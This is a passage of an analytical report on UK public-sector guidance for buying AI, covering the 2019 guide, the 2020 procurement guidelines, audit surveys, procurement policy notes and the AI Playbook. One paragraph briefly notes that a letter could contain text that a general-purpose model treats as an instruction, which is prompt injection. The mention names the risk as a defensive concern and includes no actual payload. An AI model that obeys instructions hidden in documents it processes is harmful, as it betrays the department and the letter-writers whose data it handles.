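This second argument is weak, because explainability would help a new supplier find faults but would not give it the rights it needs to take over the system. If the letter-sorting system could show that it sent a letter to the payments team because of the words "refund" and "overpaid", a rival supplier would understand the decision. It would still have no right to the model, the code or the labelled letters, and could not run the system without them. A department that held all of these, with good documentation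 and a licence to change them, could hand even a very opaque model to a new supplier.

The guidelines mention open standards and royalty-free licences, but only as things that good practice "could involve". The World Economic Forum went further, advising buyers to seek lasting ownership of the data and, at a minimum, shared ownership of what the model produces and access to the rest. It also wanted organisations other than the original supplier to be able to maintain and audit the system.

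Standard contracts can fill some of the gap. According to the Government Commercial Agency, the AI purchasing system has its own terms on intellectual property and a schedule on exit management, but the schedule does not seem to apply automatically. An order form based on the Crown Commercial Service's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* includes schedules on prices, security and key staff, among others, but not the one on exit. Any duty to help a new supplier would have to come from the order's other terms.

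The advice on black boxes also doesn't mention that models that are easy to explain may predict less well than complex ones, a drawback the Forum acknowledged. A department might reasonably accept an opaque model for sorting letters if it checks the errors in each language and staff can redirect missorted letters. It should be much slower to accept one for deciding who receives a benefit, because the people affected need reasons they can challenge.

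### The Committee's recommendations on buying

The Committee on Standards in Public Life made two recommendations about procurement in its 2020 report. Recommendation 5 was that the government should use its purchasing power to make companies address public standards, by writing ethical requirements into tenders and contracts. Recommendation 6 was that CCS should provide practical tools to help public bodies find AI products that met their ethical requirements.

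In its 2021 reply, the government relied on the new guidelines and the AI purchasing system. The guidelines only partly answer recommendation 5, because buyers can still leave ethics out of a contract. The purchasing system was a weaker answer to recommendation 6. Buyers can filter suppliers by sector or type of AI, but the Crown Commercial Service document lists no filter for ethics.

CCS's chief executive updated the Committee in a letter of 16 November 2023, which accompanies a submission from the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology (2024). The letter describes the baseline standard as a step forward. It also says more could be done to help public bodies find suitable products, "which has not been done". The same sentence includes "we said in our report", so the Committee may have drafted it, but CCS sent it under its chief executive's name. CCS promised to review its contract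 terms and write guidance for AI buyers that would cover ethical requirements.

The guidance that followed, the Crown Commercial Service's *Buyer's Guidance*, is undated but probably from 2024, since it cites procurement policy note 02/24 and uses a name that the government gave one of its units in February 2024. It is short and is mostly links and a list of things to consider, many of them headings from the 2020 guidelines. It also points buyers to its publisher's checklist, *Data ethics requirements for RM6200 Artificial Intelligence Suppliers*, which has questions they can add to a tender. The first question is very close to one in the Forum's workbook.

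The questions help with recommendation 5, since a buyer can copy them into a tender. They do not meet recommendation 6, because they help a buyer examine suppliers that have already bid, whereas the Committee wanted help with finding suitable products.

### Critics, and the case for flexibility

Albert Sanchez-Graells, who commented on the draft guidelines in 2019, has a more basic objection to this approach. In *Responsibly Buying Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that the UK is relying on public buyers to regulate AI through their contracts, a job they are poorly equipped to do. Buyers often know less about the technology than their suppliers. They also have a conflict of interest, because they would be policing systems their own organisations want to use. He has proposed giving the task to an independent authority.

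In *Buying AI* (2024), the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, examined the guidance available to councils. It found no clear and comprehensive account of how to buy AI in the public interest. This is a particular problem for small councils, which may have nobody with time to reconcile overlapping documents.

The best argument for flexible guidance is that AI purchases vary widely in risk. Rules strict enough for the riskiest purchases would be excessive for the rest, and the paperwork could deter the small firms that the government hoped to attract. Procurement law also requires demands to be proportionate. Fixed numbers can also do harm, as the Indian tender showed, and detailed clauses written in 2020 might have suited later products poorly.

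These are good reasons to let buyers choose their own performance targets and methods, but weaker ones for leaving every protection optional. The government could have required a few things in every contract, such as access to the data, a test of errors for each affected group and a plan for changing supplier, and let the amount of work depend on the risk. For the letter-sorting system, that might have added only a few pages to the contract.

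## Whether public bodies used the guidance, and what has followed it

Many official documents refer to the 2019 guide and the procurement guidelines. It is much harder to find a public body that says it followed either, or to show that the advice changed a project or a tender. A reference is weak evidence of use, because officials can link to a document without reading it.

### References in official documents

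The clearest reference to the guidance is in the UK Government's *PPN 02/24 Improving Transparency of AI use in Procurement* (2024), a policy note for central departments and their agencies. The government told commercial teams to "take note of existing guidance" when buying AI and cited the procurement guidelines in a footnote. An annex lists nine pieces of guidance. Five are the procurement guidelines, the 2019 guide and three parts of that guide, which are listed separately because they have their own web pages.

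The note also covers suppliers using language models to write bids and building AI into ordinary products, both of which were happening by 2024. The guidelines do not, as they are for buyers who know they are buying AI. In the note's example, the buyer of a video conferencing system that can also transcribe meetings has to decide whether the supplier may train other models on the transcripts. The government drafted three sample questions for tenders, asking whether a bidder used AI to write its bid or would use it to deliver the service. Buyers are not meant to score the answers.

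PPN 017, the UK Government's *Improving Transparency of AI use in Procurement* (2023), replaced PPN 02/24 in February 2025. It gives November 2023 as the original date of issue, but PPN 02/24 appeared on 25 March 2024. The March date is more likely to be right, because the Crown Commercial Service was still planning such a note in mid-November 2023.

The new version, PPN 017, does not change the policy, and its annex is almost the same as before. It still directs buyers to both older documents. It also directs them to the Generative AI Framework, which the government had replaced with the AI Playbook two weeks before PPN 017 took effect, and does not mention the Playbook. Officials seem to have carried the list over without much checking, so its references to the older documents are weak evidence that anyone still relied on them.

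Other references are no stronger as evidence of use. Defra's *Useful Links*, a page on the environment department's AI standards site, lists the 2019 guide and several of its chapters among many other links. In a 2024 follow-up to its report on AI, the Committee on Standards in Public Life said the government's central digital office had "recently published" guidance on buying and using generative AI. But the footnote for the buying guidance leads to the 2020 guidelines, which the Office for AI had published more than three years earlier.

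### What public bodies told the Committee

In July 2023, Evans (2023), then chair of the Committee on Standards in Public Life, wrote to 31 departments, councils, police forces and other bodies to ask whether they used AI in decision-making and how they governed it. Thirteen replied, one with a nil return. The Committee did not ask about the 2019 guide or the 2020 guidelines, and its summary of the replies mentions neither. This is not evidence that nobody followed the advice, because a summary can leave things out and a body can use guidance without naming it.

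Many of the bodies described arrangements of their own:

- HM Revenue and Customs, the tax authority, used a Predictive Analytics Handbook and a quality checklist.
- The Ministry of Defence had adopted its own ethics principles and set up an advisory panel.
- The Ministry of Justice had developed a risk assessment from the Aqua Book, the government's general guidance on analysis.
- The Department for Work and Pensions had added fairness, human review and explainability to its data protection impact assessment.

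Some of what public bodies did matches the 2019 guide, but they may not have taken it from there. The Department for Work and Pensions was compiling a live list of its AI systems, which a department could decide to do without reading the guide. The Crown Commercial Service kept separate test data, as any competent data scientist does. However, officials may have used the guide when they wrote their own handbooks, and a survey of this kind would miss that effect.

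The Committee on Standards in Public Life also wrote to 49 regulators, of which 25 responded. It reported the view of the Food Standards Agency, which was replying as a regulator, that guidance was "crowded, inconsistent and providing limited practical guidance". The Committee's *Regulators Progress Update* includes the agency's full reply, which shows that the agency was quoting its own words from 2020. By September 2023 it thought there had been progress, but that the situation was "much the same" overall. It found the guidance very detailed and heavily theoretical, with few practical examples.

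The agency drew partly on its own experience of using AI, and it wanted help for small departments in putting the frameworks into practice. It listed six sources of support that it had used or knew about, including Leslie's ethics guidance and the Data Ethics Framework. The list does not name the procurement guidelines, although an entry for the Cabinet Office's "existing cross-government advice" might cover them. The agency had taken part in the pilot of those guidelines, but the Committee had asked about help with regulating AI, so the agency had little reason to mention buying it.

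### The National Audit Office's survey

The best figures on AI in central government at the time come from the National Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024). The office, which audits public spending for Parliament, surveyed 89 government bodies in autumn 2023 and received answers from 87. It found that 37% had deployed AI, typically for one or two purposes each, and another 37% were piloting or planning it. Only 21% had an AI strategy. Difficulty recruiting or keeping skilled staff was a barrier for 70%, lack of funding for 70%, and lack of good data for 62%. The government's own review had found much the same obstacles in 2019.

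Figures on AI adoption do not measure use of the guidance. One department may have followed the 2019 guide carefully and found that a web form would meet its needs without AI, while another may have deployed several AI systems without consulting it.

A few answers are more useful because they concern practices the guide recommends. Of the 32 bodies that had deployed AI, 24 said they always or usually had a named person accountable for each use. But 15 kept no register of their live systems, and only 15 had risk and quality checks that explicitly covered AI. Not having a register is easier to excuse in a body with one system, and the guide presented registers only as an option. Even so, more than four years after the guide appeared, many of the bodies that most needed this advice were not following it.

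In the survey, 49% of bodies agreed that a lack of guidance was a barrier to using AI, and 17% disagreed. The Food Standards Agency, by contrast, complained that there was too much. The two views can be partly reconciled, because some bodies told the National Audit Office in interviews that they found the range of guidance hard to navigate and did not know where to go for a definitive view. The survey also came before the government's detailed guidance on generative AI, so some respondents may have wanted help with a technology that the older documents did not cover.

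Procurement was a smaller worry. About as many bodies disagreed (32%) as agreed (31%) that it was a barrier, and only 26% rated central support with it as very important, the lowest share for any of the 11 kinds of support in the survey. This could mean that the procurement guidelines and CCS's purchasing system were working, or that most bodies had bought too little AI to run into trouble. Suppliers or other outside partners had helped to develop 29 of the 74 systems in use, and bodies had bought another five off the shelf.

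These answers are self-reported, and the auditors did not verify them. The survey also excluded smaller agencies, the NHS, councils and schools, so it cannot be used to assess the Ada Lovelace Institute's concern about councils.

The government had encouraged public bodies to use the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a voluntary template for publishing how an algorithmic tool works and why a body uses it. The auditors found that only 8 of the 32 bodies with AI said they always or usually complied. In February 2024 the government announced that it would make the standard mandatory for departments. Following the standard takes more work than reading a guide, but the low compliance supports the Committee's objection that public bodies were free to ignore good advice.

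### Effects on projects and tenders

The pilot of the draft procurement guidelines is the closest thing to evidence that either document changed what a public body did, but it is only modest evidence because the people who wrote the guidelines also ran the pilot. The surveys by the Committee and the National Audit Office did not measure compliance with either document.

A researcher could measure the influence of the procurement guidelines by collecting AI tenders from before and after June 2020 and checking each one for features the guidelines recommend, such as a problem statement, a list of known flaws in the data and a plan for the end of the contract. A rise in these features would not prove that the guidelines caused it, because buyers were also learning about AI from other sources. But if there were no rise, it would be hard to argue that the guidelines had made much difference.

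The same caution applies to buyers abroad. In the guidelines, the UK Government described the Forum's toolkit as a way to help procurement professionals "across the globe". The toolkit includes cases from Bahrain, Dubai and India, but a purchase's inclusion doesn't show that the buyer followed the advice. The Indian patent office's tender plainly did not follow it, because it left its accuracy target undefined.

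### How general-purpose models dated the advice

The 2019 guide assumes that a team will train a model on its own data or buy one built for a particular task. It also lists being imaginative among the things AI generally cannot do. Public bodies can now buy access to general-purpose models that draft text, summarise documents and answer questions without any training by the buyer. The UK Government's *Artificial intelligence resources for the public sector* describes a trial in late 2024 in which 20,000 government employees used Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into office software.

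The invented department that sorts letters could now skip much of the work in the guide's alpha stage by writing a short description of what each team handles and having a general-purpose model choose a team for each letter. It would no longer need the 6,000 training letters, but it would still need the 2,000 test letters to find out how often the model was wrong in English and in Welsh, and whether it was better than the keyword rule.

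The department would also have new problems. If the supplier replaced the model with a newer version, the department would have to repeat the test. Someone could write a letter containing text that the model treats as an instruction, which is called prompt injection. Unless the department ran the model on its own systems, it would be sending people's letters to an outside company, so the contract would have to limit what the company could do with them.

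The procurement guidelines remain more relevant than the 2019 guide, since a buyer still has to describe the problem, compare bids and plan for the end of the contract. Their weakness is that they are written for a department that has decided to buy AI. When a supplier adds an AI feature to software that a department already uses, there may be no tender in which to ask the questions the guidelines recommend.

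### From the Generative AI Framework to the AI Playbook

The government first issued separate guidance on generative AI. The Cabinet Office's *Generative AI Framework for HMG*, published in January 2024, set out ten principles for using the technology safely, and the government described it as "incomplete". According to the National Audit Office, the central digital office planned to issue broader guidance by that summer, but the *Artificial Intelligence Playbook for the UK Government* (UK Government, 2025) did not appear until 10 February 2025. The Playbook extended the ten principles to all kinds of AI, and the government withdrew the framework.

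The Playbook lists how it differs from the framework, but the list does not mention the 2019 guide. The Playbook covers many of the same topics as the guide and uses a newer definition of AI from the OECD, which includes systems that generate content as well as those that make predictions or decisions.

The government was also more open about who had helped than it had been about Faculty's part in the 2019 guide. The acknowledgements list Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, but not what each company contributed.

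Comparing the Playbook with the older documents shows how the advice has changed.

**Whether to use AI.** The Playbook keeps the emphasis on users' needs and turns the guide's point about simpler technology into one of its ten principles, using the right tool for the job. It advises teams to concentrate on problems that only AI can solve or where AI has significant advantages. It also adds a short list of uses to avoid. Teams should be cautious about fully automating significant decisions, such as those about someone's health, and should not use AI on its own where it could seriously harm people. The 2019 guide mainly advised teams to do more ethical work as the risk increased.

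The government moved much of the technical advice out of the main document and into online courses and a series of articles called AI Insights. This makes sense because many readers will never train a model, but teams that do have to look in more places. Public bodies had already complained that the guidance was hard to navigate.

The Playbook fills a gap in the 2019 guide by suggesting that teams might assess a model's accuracy against the protected characteristics in the Equality Act 2010, such as age, disability, race and sex. Language is not on the Act's list, so a team that checked only those characteristics could still miss the problem with the Welsh letters. The team might find it by following the Playbook's advice on user research, which is to look for people whom a service excludes and find out why.

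The Playbook is more realistic about black boxes than the procurement guidelines. It says that some kinds of machine learning may be impossible to explain, or explainable only with some loss of performance. This fits with its emphasis on testing, record-keeping and telling the public when they are dealing with AI. There has been less progress on vendor lock-in. The Playbook's list of advice for buyers writing their requirements says to "consider strategies to avoid" lock-in, but does not include any strategies.

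The Playbook is also becoming outdated. Claims about what AI cannot do tend to go out of date sooner than advice about testing and responsibility. The Playbook's first principle includes the claim that AI systems "currently lack reasoning and contextual awareness", which is no longer true of the best models.

### Which guidance applies now

The procurement guidelines are still in use, at least officially. In 2019, Computer Weekly's *Government launches guidelines for AI procurement* reported that they would be a "living document", and the final text includes a promise to update them as government use of AI evolves. But according to a copy of their GOV.UK page, the government had neither updated nor withdrawn them by December 2025. In January 2025 the government added a new entry for them to its listing of data ethics guidance. They also come first in the Playbook's list of guidance on buying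 AI.

Central departments must follow the *Digital, Data and Technology Playbook*, a general guide to buying technology that includes advice on AI, or explain why they have not. They have never had a similar obligation to follow the 2020 guidelines.

The status of the 2019 guide is less clear. PPN 017 links to it, but the government's main AI resources page, last updated in June 2025, lists the Playbook and leaves out both older documents. More recent guidance also cites the Playbook. The National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (May 2026) names the Playbook and the transparency standard as examples of cross-government guidance, and notes that each department is responsible for applying guidance locally. The Government Analysis Function's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) guidance, best practice and standards* directs analysts to the Playbook and to the new ethics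 framework for data and AI.

Later guidance repeats some of the guide's ideas in firmer language, including the central list of AI systems. The UK Government's *AI governance*, online in July 2026, advises that organisations "should set up" an inventory of their systems, in addition to the public records that the transparency standard requires.

The Playbook is also out of date on procurement law. It describes the Procurement Act 2023 as still to come, but the Act began to apply to new purchases on 24 February 2025, two weeks after the Playbook came out. The older regulations still cover purchases that began before the Act took effect.

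The government has also considered putting requirements on suppliers. In February 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced AI Management Essentials, a minimum standard of good practice for companies that sell AI, and said it would consult on making the standard compulsory in public procurement. It then consulted on AI Management Essentials itself from November 2024 to January 2025. In the Playbook, the government still described using the standard in procurement as a plan. A compulsory version would go further than the 2020 guidelines, because suppliers would have to meet the standard even if the buyer did not ask about it.
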